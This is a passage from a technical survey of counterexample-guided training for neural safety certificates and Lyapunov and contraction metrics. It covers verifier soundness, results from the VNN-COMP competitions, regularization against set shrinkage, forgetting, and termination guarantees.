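| Quadrotor | Timeout | 2.9 | 141.0 | Timeout |
| Cart Pole | Timeout | 171.5 | 133.2 | 1,009.1 |
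| Point Mass | 1,216.6 | 48.2 | 61.2 | Timeout |
| Robot Arm | 178.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 1,071.8 |
| Robot Dog | Timeout | 311.9 | 1,043.9 | Iteration limit |

APA made the final verifier call 224 times faster on Unicycle and 145 times faster on Lane Keep than it was without regularization. These speedups are much larger than the average reduction in pieces, which may be because the forward invariance query contains the value network twice, and often a dynamics network as well, so the reductions can compound. On Quadrotor, the loop timed out after two hours without regularization, while the final proof with APA took 2.9 seconds. These two times aren't directly comparable, because the two-hour limit covers all of fine-tuning, including searches and failed verifier calls.

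The case for APA over weight decay is less clear. Weight decay was faster on Double Integrator, Pendulum and Cart Pole, and almost as fast on Unicycle, Point Mass and Robot Arm. APA had a large advantage on Lane Keep, Quadrotor and Robot Dog. Yang and colleagues attribute APA's lead on nonlinear tasks to the dynamics networks, which weight decay does not simplify. That explanation fits Quadrotor and Robot Dog but not Pendulum and Cart Pole, which are also nonlinear. The table has one figure per task and method, so chance may explain the smaller differences.

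APA also led to a lower prediction error for the dynamics and a higher true feasible rate for the certificates than weight decay did. But as Yang and colleagues raised the penalty's weight, the dynamics error rose and the certified sets shrank, while the number of pieces kept falling. They chose a weight of 0.01 for dynamics networks and 0.0001 for value networks.

Another way to save time is to simplify the network only where the verifier has to check it. *SEEV* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024) does this for neural barrier functions in continuous time, where an exact verifier has to check only the pieces that the boundary passes through. It adds a term to the training loss that reduces the number of these pieces, and its verifier tries a fast sufficient test on each one before solving the exact problem. Checking only these pieces is not enough in discrete time, where violating states can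 also lie in the interior.

### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is sound if the condition holds whenever the verifier reports a proof. It is complete if it also recognizes every valid certificate, so that each violation it reports is real. A sound but incomplete verifier can cause unnecessary training by reporting false violations, but it cannot approve an invalid certificate.

Yang and colleagues describe their MILP method as sound and complete in exact arithmetic, except for states where both outputs are exactly zero. dReal is sound but not complete, because of its tolerance δ. α,β-CROWN is sound, and on a ReLU network it could in principle settle every query by fixing each neuron as active or inactive, though in practice it may run out of time first.

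However, solvers compute with rounded numbers. Gurobi, which Yang and colleagues mention, accepts solutions that violate a constraint by up to a small tolerance, one millionth by default, so it may report a counterexample at which V(f(x)) is slightly below zero. Because the tolerance loosens the constraints, on its own it can cause false alarms but not false proofs. Rounding errors in the neuron bounds or the linear programs could in principle hide a real counterexample. Yang and colleagues discuss only the loss of completeness.

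### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

The annual verification competition gives the best comparison of current tools on certificates of this kind. Its Cersyve benchmark has 12 networks with between two and six inputs and 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. Six meet their conditions and six do not, which fits the benchmark's mix of fine-tuned and pre-trained certificates. In 2026 the time limits totaled 0.3 hours, about a minute and a half per network.

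*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports the first year's results, and the 2026 organisers report the second year's. Each entry gives the numbers of proofs, valid counterexamples and wrong answers. A dash means the tool has no result on this benchmark.

| Tool | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 6 / 6 / 0 | 6 / 6 / 0 |
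| Vibecheck | – | 6 / 6 / 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 / 6 / 0 | 6 / 6 / 0 |
| PyRAT | 2 / 6 / 0 | 5 / 6 / 0 |
| CORA | 6 / 5 / 1 | 5 / 6 / 0 |
| ACT | – | 3 / 6 / 0 |
| SobolBox | 0 / 6 / 0 | 0 / 6 / 0 |
| SuperSimple | – | 0 / 6 / 0 |
| n2v | – | 0 / 6 / 0 |
| NNV | 0 / 3 / 0 | 1 / 4 / 0 |
| nnenum | – | 0 / 3 / 1 |
| Agate | – | 0 / 0 / 6 |

Only α,β-CROWN solved all 12 problems in 2025, and two other tools matched it a year later. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so CORA scored zero in 2025 with 11 correct answers and one error.

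Proofs were much harder to find than counterexamples. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool, runs a PGD search and then computes bounds once without splitting anything. It found all six counterexamples but completed no proofs. The violations in these networks are easy to find, but the proofs seem to require branch-and-bound. The benchmark probably leaves out the hardest verifier call in a training loop, when the certificate has only a few violations left. In the tests of Yarbrough and colleagues, α,β-CROWN needed almost 53 minutes on one such certificate, for a robot arm.

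### Tolerances and trust in proofs

The organisers check a reported counterexample by running the network on it. In 2025 they found that, because of rounding, the same state could violate a condition on one machine and satisfy it on another. They therefore published two sets of results, one with no tolerance and one that also accepted counterexamples that missed violating the condition by up to a millionth. Under the second rule, a tool's proof of a property counted as an error if another tool's near miss was accepted as a counterexample. Across the regular benchmarks, this raised the number of errors from 2 to 20 for CORA and from 5 to 17 for NeuralSAT, although their answers had not changed.

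Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample that satisfies the specification exactly counts as correct and can refute another tool's proof. If its input is valid but its outputs miss by up to 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the counterexample cannot refute a proof. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* acknowledges that this does not settle borderline cases, because even the reference run uses rounded numbers, while many verification methods assume exact ones. A certificate that meets its conditions by a clear margin avoids these borderline cases.

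Counterexamples are easy to check in this way, but proofs are not. Agate's six wrong answers were invalid counterexamples, which the organisers' check caught. Its developer traced them to a late bug in the code that writes counterexamples out. A bug that produced a false proof would be harder to notice, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer and can refute a proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample.

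Checking verifiers for errors matters more as developers write them faster. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool, and it came second overall in the 2026 competition. The organisers list no wrong answers from Vibecheck on the regular benchmarks and one from α,β-CROWN. Some benchmarks now include networks with known answers or hidden counterexamples, to expose unsound tools. The organisers eventually want to require verifiers to output their proofs, so that a separate program could check a certificate without relying on the verifier that approved it.

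## Retraining on violating states without losing the safe set

When the search or the verifier finds a violating state, the easiest repair is to exclude it from the certified set. Neither condition limits how many states the learner may exclude, so retraining can produce a valid certificate that covers almost no states.

### The two losses

Yang and colleagues use a separate loss for each condition. At a state that breaks constraint satisfaction, V has to rise. For n such states, the loss is:

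L_con = −(1/n) Σ V(xᵢ)

At a state x that breaks forward invariance, the learner can either raise V(x) until x is outside the set, like its successor, or lower V(f(x)) until the successor is inside. For m such states, the loss rewards both:

L_inv = (1/m) Σ [V(f(xᵢ)) − V(xᵢ)]

Either repair can be the right one, and a single step does not show which. In the one-dimensional example, where the safe states are those with |x| ≤ 2, the state 2.4 moves to 2.6. Both are unsafe, so the learner should exclude 2.4. The state 1.5 moves to 1.25, and both are safe. If the certificate wrongly excludes 1.25, then 1.5 is a counterexample, and the learner should bring 1.25 back in.

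The second loss has a weakness, because it depends only on the difference between two values. With V(x) = |x| − b, it becomes:

V(f(x)) − V(x) = (|f(x)| − b) − (|x| − b) = |f(x)| − |x|

The loss does not depend on b because b cancels. At x = 2.4 the loss is 0.2 for any b, so gradient descent does not change b, and the boundary stays at 2.5. b only affects which states count as violating and enter the batch. L_con would lower b if a state broke constraint satisfaction, but none does when b is 2.5.

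If the slope is adjustable, the boundary can even move the wrong way. For V(x) = a|x| − b, the boundary is at b/a and the loss at 2.4 is 0.2a, so gradient descent reduces a. Going from a = 1 to a = 0.9 cuts the loss from 0.2 to 0.18 but moves the boundary from 2.5 out to 2.78. The set keeps growing until its boundary passes 3, where L_con starts to push the boundary back.

A real network has many more weights and can change V locally, but its output bias plays the same role as −b and likewise cancels from L_inv.

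### Why the certified set shrinks

An empty set meets both conditions, so a network that outputs 1 everywhere passes verification. The two losses penalize states that the certificate wrongly includes, but a safe state that it wrongly excludes adds to either loss only if its predecessor is still in the set.

Yang and colleagues suggest that L_inv causes the shrinkage, since V(x) and V(f(x)) can both rise while the difference between them falls. Another likely cause is that a correction at one state affects others. If a small gradient step of size η raises V at x, the value at another state y changes by about:

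ΔV(y) ≈ η ∇V(x) · ∇V(y)

These gradients, taken with respect to the network's weights, are usually similar for neighbouring states, so V rises at y as well. This helps if y is also violating, but near the boundary it can make the certificate exclude safe states. The predecessors of those states may then become counterexamples, as 1.5 did when the certificate excluded 1.25, and the error spreads backwards along trajectories.

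When Yang and colleagues trained with these two losses alone, the true feasible rate (TFR) was 0.014 on Cart Pole and 0.000 on Robot Arm. The Robot Arm run reached a valid certificate in only 3,500 iterations, but the certificate included none of the sampled safe states. A better search did not help, and in a separate test of four versions of the loop, only the version with a remedy for shrinkage produced a useful certificate on this task.

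Certificates that must cover a given set of starting states have some protection against losing the safe set. In *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) train certificates for a spacecraft docking task, using a loss term that penalizes high values at the starting states. They still warn that if the training data contain too few of these states, the network may learn high values wherever the losses allow. The Cersyve-9 tasks have no required starting set, so the loss has to reward a large certified set in some other way.

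### Lowering V at random states

The simplest remedy is to add the average value at random states to the loss:

L_random = α (1/n) Σ V(xᵢ), with xᵢ drawn uniformly from the state space

Chang, Roohi and Gao used this kind of term for Lyapunov functions, and Liu and colleagues used it for barrier functions. Yang and colleagues call it random state regularization. The weight α sets the term's strength.

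In the one-dimensional example, this term increases b at a constant rate, even when the set is already too large. It lowers V at the unsafe state 2.4 just as much as at the safe state 1.9, so the search may have to find and remove the same violations again. Much of the term's effect is also on states deep inside the set, where lowering V has no benefit.

### Lowering V only at entering states

Yang and colleagues proposed a more selective term, entering state regularization, which relies on a simple theorem. Suppose X is a feasible region and x is a state outside it that satisfies the constraint h(x) ≤ 0 and whose successor f(x) is in X. Then X ∪ {x} is also a feasible region, because x and every state in X meet both conditions.

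By the same argument, we can add all such states at once and then repeat the step. In the one-dimensional example with b = 1.5, every state with |x| up to 1.667 is either in the set or enters it in one step. Adding these states moves the boundary to 1.667, and further rounds move it to 1.778 and 1.852. The distance to 2 falls by a third each round, as it did when the loop approached 2 from above by cutting.

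In each iteration, the program samples 1,000 random states and keeps those that satisfy three conditions:

h(x) ≤ −δ, V(x) > 0, V(f(x)) ≤ −δ

The loss then includes 0.1 times the average of V over these states. Once V(x) reaches zero, x no longer passes the filter, and this term stops lowering V(x). The margin δ, set to 0.01, is included because lowering V at one state also lowers it at neighbours, some of which may not be entering states.

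The theorem requires X to be a feasible region, but before verification the certified set is only a candidate. Suppose the certificate wrongly includes a small patch around 2.6. The state 2.4 moves to 2.6, so it passes the filter and the loss lowers V at 2.4. But from 2.6 the object moves to 2.9 and then 3.35, which breaks the safety rule.

Yang and colleagues argue that such mistakes are uncommon, because pre-training produces a set close to the true one and fine-tuning soon makes it smaller than the true set. A smaller set can still contain unsafe states, but the verifier will reject any set that does, so a mistake adds iterations without compromising safety.

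The method also needs a nonempty set to grow from. An empty set has no entering states, so entering state regularization can help prevent a collapse but cannot reverse one. It cannot add safe states whose trajectories never reach the current set, either.

### What the remedies gain and cost

The table compares no regularization with the two remedies that Yang and colleagues tested. Each entry gives the TFR, with the number of fine-tuning iterations in brackets.

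| Task | No regularization | Random states | Entering states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double Integrator | 0.897 (1,100) | 0.960 (1,200) | 0.940 (1,200) |
| Pendulum | 0.856 (1,000) | 0.952 (1,000) | 0.962 (1,000) |
| Unicycle | 0.671 (1,200) | 0.907 (3,900) | 0.911 (6,900) |
| Lane Keep | 0.651 (3,500) | 0.693 (1,600) | 0.750 (5,900) |
| Quadrotor | 0.872 (2,200) | 0.901 (2,300) | 0.906 (1,600) |
| Cart Pole | 0.014 (4,100) | 0.207 (14,500) | 0.404 (2,400) |
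| Point Mass | 0.180 (1,600) | 0.549 (7,500) | 0.594 (8,600) |
| Robot Arm | 0.000 (3,500) | 0.405 (79,300) | 0.403 (25,200) |
| Robot Dog | 0.659 (4,000) | 0.865 (12,200) | 0.872 (6,300) |

Both remedies increased the TFR on every task. The choice between them mattered much less, except on Cart Pole, where entering states gave almost twice the coverage of random states. On five tasks the two TFRs differed by at most about 0.01. Differences that small could easily be noise, because the table has one run per task and method, and the TFR had a standard deviation of about 0.08 in Clement and colleagues' PGD runs on Robot Arm.

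Entering state regularization produced larger sets but needed more iterations than no regularization on six tasks, including about six times as many on Unicycle and seven times as many on Robot Arm. Runs without regularization can finish quickly because a set that has lost most of its states has few left that could violate a condition. Iteration counts are therefore comparable only between certificates with similar coverage.

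The total over all nine tasks was 22,200 iterations without regularization, 59,100 with entering states and 123,500 with random states. Most of the difference between the two regularization methods comes from Robot Arm, where they reached the same coverage. The random method needed fewer iterations than the entering-state method on Unicycle, Lane Keep and Point Mass, although Yang and colleagues write that it does not.

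Neither remedy solves the problem completely. With entering state regularization, the certificates for Cart Pole and Robot Arm still exclude about 60% of the safe states. The Robot Arm certificate lost most of these states in about the first 10,000 iterations, while the search was still returning many counterexamples.

Clement and colleagues found that training on states from whole violating regions can recover some of this coverage on Robot Arm, but that it made little difference on Cart Pole.

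Clement and colleagues deliberately shrink the initial set by calibrating the network during pre-training, which makes the later verification easier.

### Storing counterexamples

The simplest approach is to keep every counterexample, as Abate and colleagues do. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) likewise minimizes a loss over all those found so far. Yang and colleagues keep a growing store and draw a random batch of each type from it in every iteration.

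Old counterexamples can cause harm if the loss keeps falling after a violation has been fixed. L_con and L_inv both do this, so a repaired state that stays in the batch continues to push V up. Clement and colleagues avoid this by rechecking the stored states before each update. They also refill the store with new samples when it runs low, so the training data follow the current certificate.

Another solution is to change the loss. Let v measure a violation, with v > 0 when the condition fails. A hinge loss, max(v, 0), gives no push once the condition holds. Mandal and colleagues use a hinge with a margin of 0.0001 and train until the loss is exactly zero before they call the verifier. This leaves repaired states close to the limit, where the next update can easily break them again. Yarbrough and colleagues use a smooth version:

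φ(v) = (1/8) log(1 + e^(8v))

The loss has a slope of 0.5 at v = 0, 0.31 at v = −0.1 and 0.02 at v = −0.5, so states that barely meet a condition still influence training, while states that meet it comfortably have almost no effect. Yarbrough and colleagues also add a new sample of ordinary states in each iteration so that the learner does not train only on past failures.

### Multiplying counterexamples

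Many later loops follow Abate et al. and Peruffo et al. in adding points near each counterexample. *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (2023) uses this approach for a wider range of certificates. Mandal et al. use it too, and cut the learning rate from 0.005 in the first round to 0.0001 in later rounds to keep the network from overfitting to the counterexamples.

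In *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) train certificates to show that disturbances do not grow as they pass through a group such as a line of vehicles. They make 20 noisy copies of each counterexample. The initial dataset has 30,000 pairs of states, so the copies of one counterexample amount to less than 0.1% of it. The original data help preserve what the network has learned, but they also reduce the counterexample's influence on training.

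Some noisy copies do not violate any condition, so the choice of loss matters. A hinge loss is zero for copies that meet the condition by more than its margin, but L_inv would treat every copy as a violation. In the one-dimensional example, a copy of the unsafe state 2.02 could be 1.97, which is safe, and L_inv would still push V up there. Checking each copy before training, as Clement and colleagues do with their samples, avoids this problem.

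### Forgetting earlier repairs

The formula for ΔV(y) also shows that one repair can undo another. If the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions, raising V at x lowers it at y. If y is an unsafe state that the learner had excluded, it can then return to the certified set. When training on new data causes a severe loss of earlier learning, machine-learning researchers call it catastrophic forgetting.

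Few studies of safety certificates measure forgetting. Yang and colleagues list forgetting and inefficient search as the two possible reasons why a search might keep finding counterexamples until the iteration limit. Their plot for Robot Arm shows the total number of counterexamples found, without separating new violations from returning ones. Clement and colleagues recheck their stored states but do not report how many had been repaired and then failed again. That count would be easy to add, because evaluating such a small network at a few thousand states takes very little time.

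The indirect evidence of forgetting is hard to interpret. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* reports that counterexamples accumulated and training failed when the loop started from a poor initial network. Forgetting could explain this, but the network may also never have removed the violations in the first place. To avoid this failure, the method shapes the certificate almost completely before the loop begins and then makes only small changes.

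Zhou and colleagues needed two, three and six rounds for their three test systems. They plot the training loss, which jumps when new counterexamples enter the data and then falls again. Adding states that the network gets wrong raises the average loss even if nothing else changes, so the jump does not show forgetting.

Clearer measurements come from other kinds of network. *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression* (2024) reports a test of a classifier that learned its classes in several rounds. After the last round, accuracy was 95.2% and 96.9% on the two newest classes, but 0.0% on the six classes for which that round had neither training data nor constraints to preserve earlier results. When the researchers kept some of the old data, accuracy ranged from 74.8% to 97.9% across the classes. This test is harsher than certificate retraining, where new counterexamples often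 lie close to old ones, but it shows how much keeping old data can help.

*SoundnessBench* (2024) describes a problem closer to the one in certificate training. It trains networks to resist adversarial attacks while keeping planted counterexamples. Training only on the newest attack in each round had trouble converging, because correcting the network for one attack often undid the corrections for earlier ones. Keeping the planted counterexamples conflicted with these corrections, much as a term that enlarges the certified set conflicts with L_con and L_inv.

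Retraining does not always cause forgetting. In *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (2018), researchers added misclassified images to the training set of an image-recognition model over three cycles. Accuracy on the original test set rose with the proportions of new images they chose. Counterexamples also became harder to find, taking about 6, 14 and 26 hours to generate in the three cycles. But average accuracy can rise even if the model gets worse on some images, and a safety certificate is invalid if it fails at a single state.

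Repair can also protect correct behaviour directly. *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works* (2023) uses a verifier to identify states that the controller handles correctly, then protects them during the repair. The paper notes that existing repair methods did not preserve what already worked.

For some conditions, the network's design can rule out forgetting. Mandal and colleagues hard-code a high value for every unsafe state, so no weight update can bring one into the certified set. The same idea works for constraint satisfaction if the certificate outputs the larger of V(x) and h(x), since this maximum can be zero or below only where the state satisfies the constraint. Forward invariance has no such simple fix, because it depends on the certificate's value at two states.

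## When the loop ends and when it does not

A training loop can guarantee soundness, termination, or both. Soundness means that every certificate the loop returns is valid, and termination means that the loop eventually returns one. Most loops for neural certificates guarantee only soundness.

*Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (Preciado, 2026) proves soundness in one sentence. Training affects which candidates reach the verifier, but it does not affect whether a proof is valid. When Peruffo and colleagues call CEGIS "an automated and sound procedure", "sound" refers only to this guarantee.

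Guaranteeing that the loop ends requires proof that its rounds make progress. Ordinary gradient training provides no such proof, because an update can bring back violations that earlier updates removed. Yang and colleagues finished all nine of their tasks, but they write that their loop may fail to find a useful certificate even where one exists. A run that reaches its iteration limit therefore doesn't show that no useful certificate exists.

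An empty certified set is always valid, so a guarantee that the loop ends is useful only if the certificate must also cover something, such as a given set of starting states.

### Cutting away candidates

The strongest termination proofs apply to candidates that are linear in their trainable parameters. The Lyapunov candidate V = x² + ky² from the earlier example has one such parameter, k. Its rate of change, 2x²(y − 1) − 2ky², is negative at a state with y ≠ 0 only if:

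k > x²(y − 1)/y²

Suppose the learner proposes k = 1,000 and the verifier returns the state x = 90, y = 3. k must be above 1,800 at this state, so the counterexample rules out every value up to 1,800, not only the 1,000 the learner tried.

This alone doesn't guarantee that the loop ends. A learner that only has to satisfy the stored states could propose 1,801 next, then a value slightly above the next bound, and approach the valid values in ever smaller steps. Proposing the middle of the remaining range prevents this. If k must lie between 0 and 4,000, the learner first tries 2,000. If that fails, the counterexample rules out at least the lower half, so the next proposal is 3,000 or more, which is valid because k only has to exceed about 2,500.

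With one parameter, each failure removes at least half the remaining range. If the range starts with length 1 and the valid values fill an interval of length 0.02, the learner can fail at most five times, because a sixth failure would leave a range shorter than the valid interval it must contain.

Chen, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, extended this idea to many parameters. Their systems follow a different linear rule, plus a constant, in each of several regions, and a ReLU network controls them. The candidate is V(x) = xᵀPx, where P is a symmetric matrix, and it must fall at every step:

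f(x)ᵀPf(x) − xᵀPx < 0 for every state x except the resting point

For a fixed state, the left-hand side is linear in the entries of P. Each counterexample therefore defines a flat surface in the space of matrices, with the rejected P on or beyond it and all valid matrices on the other side. The learner discards everything beyond the surface. This is a cutting-plane method, and it works because the valid matrices form a convex set and no cut removes any of them.

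The choice of the next P matters as much as the cut. A candidate near the edge of the remaining set may remove only a small part of it, so the learner proposes the analytic centre, a point well away from all the constraints. The analytic centre minimizes a sum of −log(slack) terms, where slack is the amount by which the candidate meets a constraint. Each term grows without limit as the candidate approaches the boundary of that constraint. The first proposal, before any counterexample, is half the identity matrix.

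The verifier solves a mixed-integer quadratic program to find the state at which V increases most. It excludes a small box around the equilibrium because the system is linear there and its eigenvalues determine whether it is stable.

Chen and colleagues prove that this loop ends after at most on the order of n³/ε² verifier calls for n state variables. The proof assumes that the valid matrices contain a ball of radius ε. If they form a thin sheet or a single point, the learner might never find one. Nobody knows ε in advance, so the proof guarantees that the loop ends but does not give a specific limit on the number of calls. With n = 6 and ε = 0.01, n³/ε² is about two million, before a constant factor.

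The method can also end by showing that no matrix P works, which happens when the cuts leave no candidates. A gradient-trained loop has no comparable way to prove failure. According to the same paper, Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan had earlier proved termination for control Lyapunov functions in continuous time, using the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits in the remaining set.

### Fine-tuning only the last layer

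A neural network is linear in the weights of its last layer, though not in all its weights together. In *Verification-Aided Learning of Neural Network Barrier Functions with Termination Guarantees*, Chen, Molu and Fazlyab (2024) use this linearity to combine ordinary training with cutting planes. They train the whole network by gradient descent, then freeze every layer except the last and search for a valid last layer with the analytic-centre method.

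The conditions must also be linear, but forward invariance, as Yang and colleagues define it, is not. Suppose two networks share their hidden layers. At some state x, the first gives V(x) = −1 and V(f(x)) = −1, and the second gives V(x) = 1 and V(f(x)) = 3. Both satisfy the implication at x, but averaging their last layers gives V(x) = 0 and V(f(x)) = 1, which violates it. The valid last layers therefore need not form a convex set. A counterexample also does not define a single cut, because the learner can repair it by either raising V(x) or lowering V(f(x)).

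Chen and colleagues instead require a barrier function B to satisfy B(f(x)) ≤ γB(x) at every state in the workspace, for a fixed γ ≥ 0. B must also be positive on a set of unsafe states and at most zero on a set of starting states, which excludes the empty certificate. All three conditions are linear in the last layer.

The drawback is a stricter condition. In the one-dimensional example, V = |x| − 1.9 is a valid safety certificate, but it fails the linear condition for every γ. It fails at x = 2.5, where the object moves outwards, if γ is at most 1, and at the centre, where the object stays put, if γ is greater than 1.

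Chen and colleagues relax the condition by giving B several outputs and replacing γ with a matrix A that has no negative entries. In one of their examples, two linear functions together certify a system for which no single linear function works. They learn A along with the network and then freeze it. The convex version must also fix in advance which output is positive on the unsafe set, because requiring only that at least one output be positive would not be a convex condition.

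If the network has M neurons before the last layer and m outputs, that layer has m(M + 1) parameters. The search takes at most on the order of (m(M + 1))²/ε² iterations if the set of valid parameters for that layer contains a ball of radius ε. The abstract claims success whenever a valid barrier function exists, but the theorem does not cover cases where one exists only with different hidden layers or a different A, or where the set of valid parameters contains no ball.

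If no last layer works, the program retrains the whole network with the counterexamples added. First it shrinks all the weights and adds random noise, because a network retrained directly from its old weights often generalizes poorly. This outer loop is not guaranteed to end.

Chen and colleagues ran the loop with and without last-layer fine-tuning, using eight random seeds and a two-hour limit. Both test systems had neural network controllers. The table gives the share of runs that found a valid barrier function.

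| System | Verifier | With last-layer fine-tuning | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator, 2 state variables | MILP | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| Double integrator, 2 state variables | α,β-CROWN | 50% | 12.5% |
| Quadrotor, 6 state variables | MILP | 100% | 100% |
| Quadrotor, 6 state variables | α,β-CROWN | 75% | 12.5% |

Fine-tuning never lowered the success rate, and it reduced the average running time. With eight runs per entry, chance could explain both differences on the double integrator, where fine-tuning had five successes against three and four against one. Chance is a less likely explanation on the quadrotor, where fine-tuning had six successes against one. If the methods were equally good, a gap at least that wide would occur about once in 25 comparisons.

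The two verifiers' results on the double integrator are not directly comparable. Chen and colleagues gave α,β-CROWN a smaller workspace because the version they used was slow to find counterexamples.

Even with the guarantee, half of the double-integrator runs with α,β-CROWN failed. The last layer there has 55 parameters, so with ε = 0.01 the bound is about 30 million iterations before the constant factor, far more than can run in two hours. The quadrotor task has six variables, but its certificate only has to cover a starting box of 2 by 10 by 5 centimetres, with each velocity known almost exactly, and exclude one small unsafe box. These results provide little evidence about certificates meant to cover most of the safe states.

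### Counting grid points

Another proof limits the number of rounds by making the set of possible counterexamples finite. Preciado trains contraction metrics, which certify that nearby trajectories approach each other at a given rate. This property differs from safety, but the learner and verifier interact in the same way. The metric is valid if a test value q(x), computed from the metric at each state x, satisfies q(x) ≤ 0 everywhere.

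The verifier evaluates q only on a grid. To cover the states in between, it computes a bound K on how fast q can change and the largest distance r from any state to the nearest grid point. It accepts the metric only if every grid point has:

q ≤ −Kr

If q is at most −Kr at every grid point, it stays at zero or below between them, because it can rise by at most Kr. The verifier is therefore sound, but it rejects some valid metrics, because q may be negative everywhere and still be above −Kr at some grid points.

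Preciado then considers an idealized learner and makes three assumptions:

- Some candidate meets the training margin at every state that may enter the data, and this margin is at least as large as any the verifier will require.
- The learner always finds a candidate that meets the margin at all stored states.
- Whenever the verifier rejects a candidate, it returns a grid point that misses the required margin.

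If each candidate certificate already passes at every stored point, every rejection adds a new grid point to the data. The grid is finite, so the loop must end by the time every grid point has been added.

The resulting limit is too large to predict how many rounds training will take. A grid with 100 points per axis has 10,000 points in two dimensions and 10¹² in six. At one round per second, 10¹² rounds would take more than 31,000 years. Preciado's main two-dimensional grid had about four million points, but the successful runs needed a median of two retraining rounds.

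The second assumption also fails in practice, because gradient descent can stop before it satisfies all the stored states. Preciado therefore does not claim that the theorem covers his learner.

A hundred points per axis might not be enough for verification. Preciado estimated the necessary grid size from the margins his metrics achieved in two dimensions. If the same ratio of margin to K held in six dimensions, the grid would need about 4 × 10¹⁷ points, or 860 per axis. He has not tested this assumption in higher dimensions.

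### A margin that is too small

A loop can also get stuck on a certificate that is already valid. Suppose the verifier requires q ≤ −0.08 at every grid point, but the learner trains with a margin of 0.05, using the hinge loss:

max(0, q(x) + 0.05)

If the largest value of q anywhere is −0.06, the metric is valid and the loss is zero at every state. The verifier still rejects the metric because −0.06 does not meet its margin, and it returns the grid points that fail. Adding these points to the training data leaves the gradient at zero, so the weights do not change and the next round ends the same way.

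Preciado proves that this can happen whenever the training margin is smaller than the verifier's. Leftover momentum in the optimizer could still move the weights, but his program resets it at the start of each round.

Some of the losses described earlier make this stall less likely. The smooth loss of Yarbrough and colleagues always has a nonzero gradient, and the forward invariance loss of Yang and colleagues still has one after a violation is repaired. A loop that drops stored states once they stop violating a condition is more likely to stall. If rounding in the solver produced a false counterexample, the loop would discard it and could submit the same certificate again.

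### A margin that grows with the certificate

The loop can still run forever if the training margin is tied to the verifier's, for example by setting it to 1.3 times the latest Kr. In the example above, the learner would then have to reach −0.104. It can do this without improving the metric, by doubling every entry. This doubles q, so the worst value becomes −0.12, which meets the new training margin. But K doubles too, and the verifier now requires a margin of 0.16. Doubling again gives −0.24 against a required margin of 0.32. However many times the learner doubles the metric, the worst value reaches only three-quarters of what the verifier requires.

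Preciado proves that such a sequence exists if the family of candidates contains every enlarged copy of a metric. The proof doesn't show that an optimizer would follow the sequence, and the metrics in his main experiments generally cannot scale in this way because they include a fixed term. As a remedy, he divides q by the trace of the metric (the sum of its diagonal entries), so scaling cancels out and only a change in the metric's shape can improve the test value.

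A safety certificate can be rescaled without changing the set it certifies. For example, doubling the last layer of a value network, including its bias, doubles V everywhere. Whether this is a problem depends on the verifier. With a grid verifier, the required margin would grow along with V. With the MILP verifier of Yang and colleagues, the margin comes from the solver's fixed tolerance, so a larger V would make the certificate easier to accept. The cutting-plane method for last layers avoids the problem by limiting every weight to a fixed range.

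### Preciado's experiments

The main tests used metrics with nine trainable parameters on a polynomial system with two state variables. Each setting had 20 runs of up to 12 retraining rounds. Preciado counted an uncertified run as diverged if K exceeded 100 times its initial value, and as stalled otherwise. "Coupled" means that the training margin follows the verifier's, and "normalized" means that the test value is divided by the trace.

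| Grid | Test value | Training margin | Certified | Stalled | Diverged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 121 × 121 | Normalized | Fixed | 1 | 19 | 0 |
| 121 × 121 | Normalized | Coupled | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 2,001 × 2,001 | Raw | Fixed | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 2,001 × 2,001 | Raw | Coupled | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 2,001 × 2,001 | Normalized | Fixed | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 2,001 × 2,001 | Normalized | Coupled | 19 | 0 | 1 |

On the coarse grid, coupling the margin stopped the learner from stalling, but K grew by a factor of up to 9.9 million. This growth came from changes in the metric's shape, not from rescaling, since the test value was normalized. The changes made q vary faster, which raised the required margin beyond what the learner could reach.

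On the fine grid, the remedies did not increase the number of certified runs. Every run with neither remedy succeeded, and the only run that failed used both. The fixed training margin was 0.05, while the verifier required a margin of at most 0.038 for the certified metrics from the version with both remedies. Because the training margin was larger than the verifier's, there was no stall for coupling to prevent. In the raw runs, coupling never changed the margin.

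A hand calculation suggests that the coarse grid was fine enough for this problem. The constant matrix with 20 and 1 on its diagonal belongs to Preciado's family of metrics. Its worst normalized test value is about −0.025, well below the −0.0032 that the coarse grid requires, so the verifier would have accepted it. The 20 diverged runs therefore failed because the learner never found this simple certificate.

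Results were worse with a small neural network as the metric. On a grid of 8,001 × 8,001 points, 13 of 20 runs produced a certificate and seven diverged. Only one of the 13 certificates would have passed on the 2,001 × 2,001 grid. In a test with three state variables, Preciado used a verifier that divides the state space into boxes, and 11 of 20 runs succeeded. The other nine reached the limit of 12,000 boxes, and retraining did not change their metrics because the loss was already zero.

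When a candidate has zero loss and still fails, improving the verifier may help more than further training. Preciado rechecked three certified metrics, unchanged, on successively finer grids, and they passed with 481, 961 and 1,921 points per axis. The box-based verifier needed 47 to 121 boxes for the same metrics and took about a tenth of a second or less, compared with three seconds for the grid check. The two checks prove slightly different margins, so the times are only roughly comparable.

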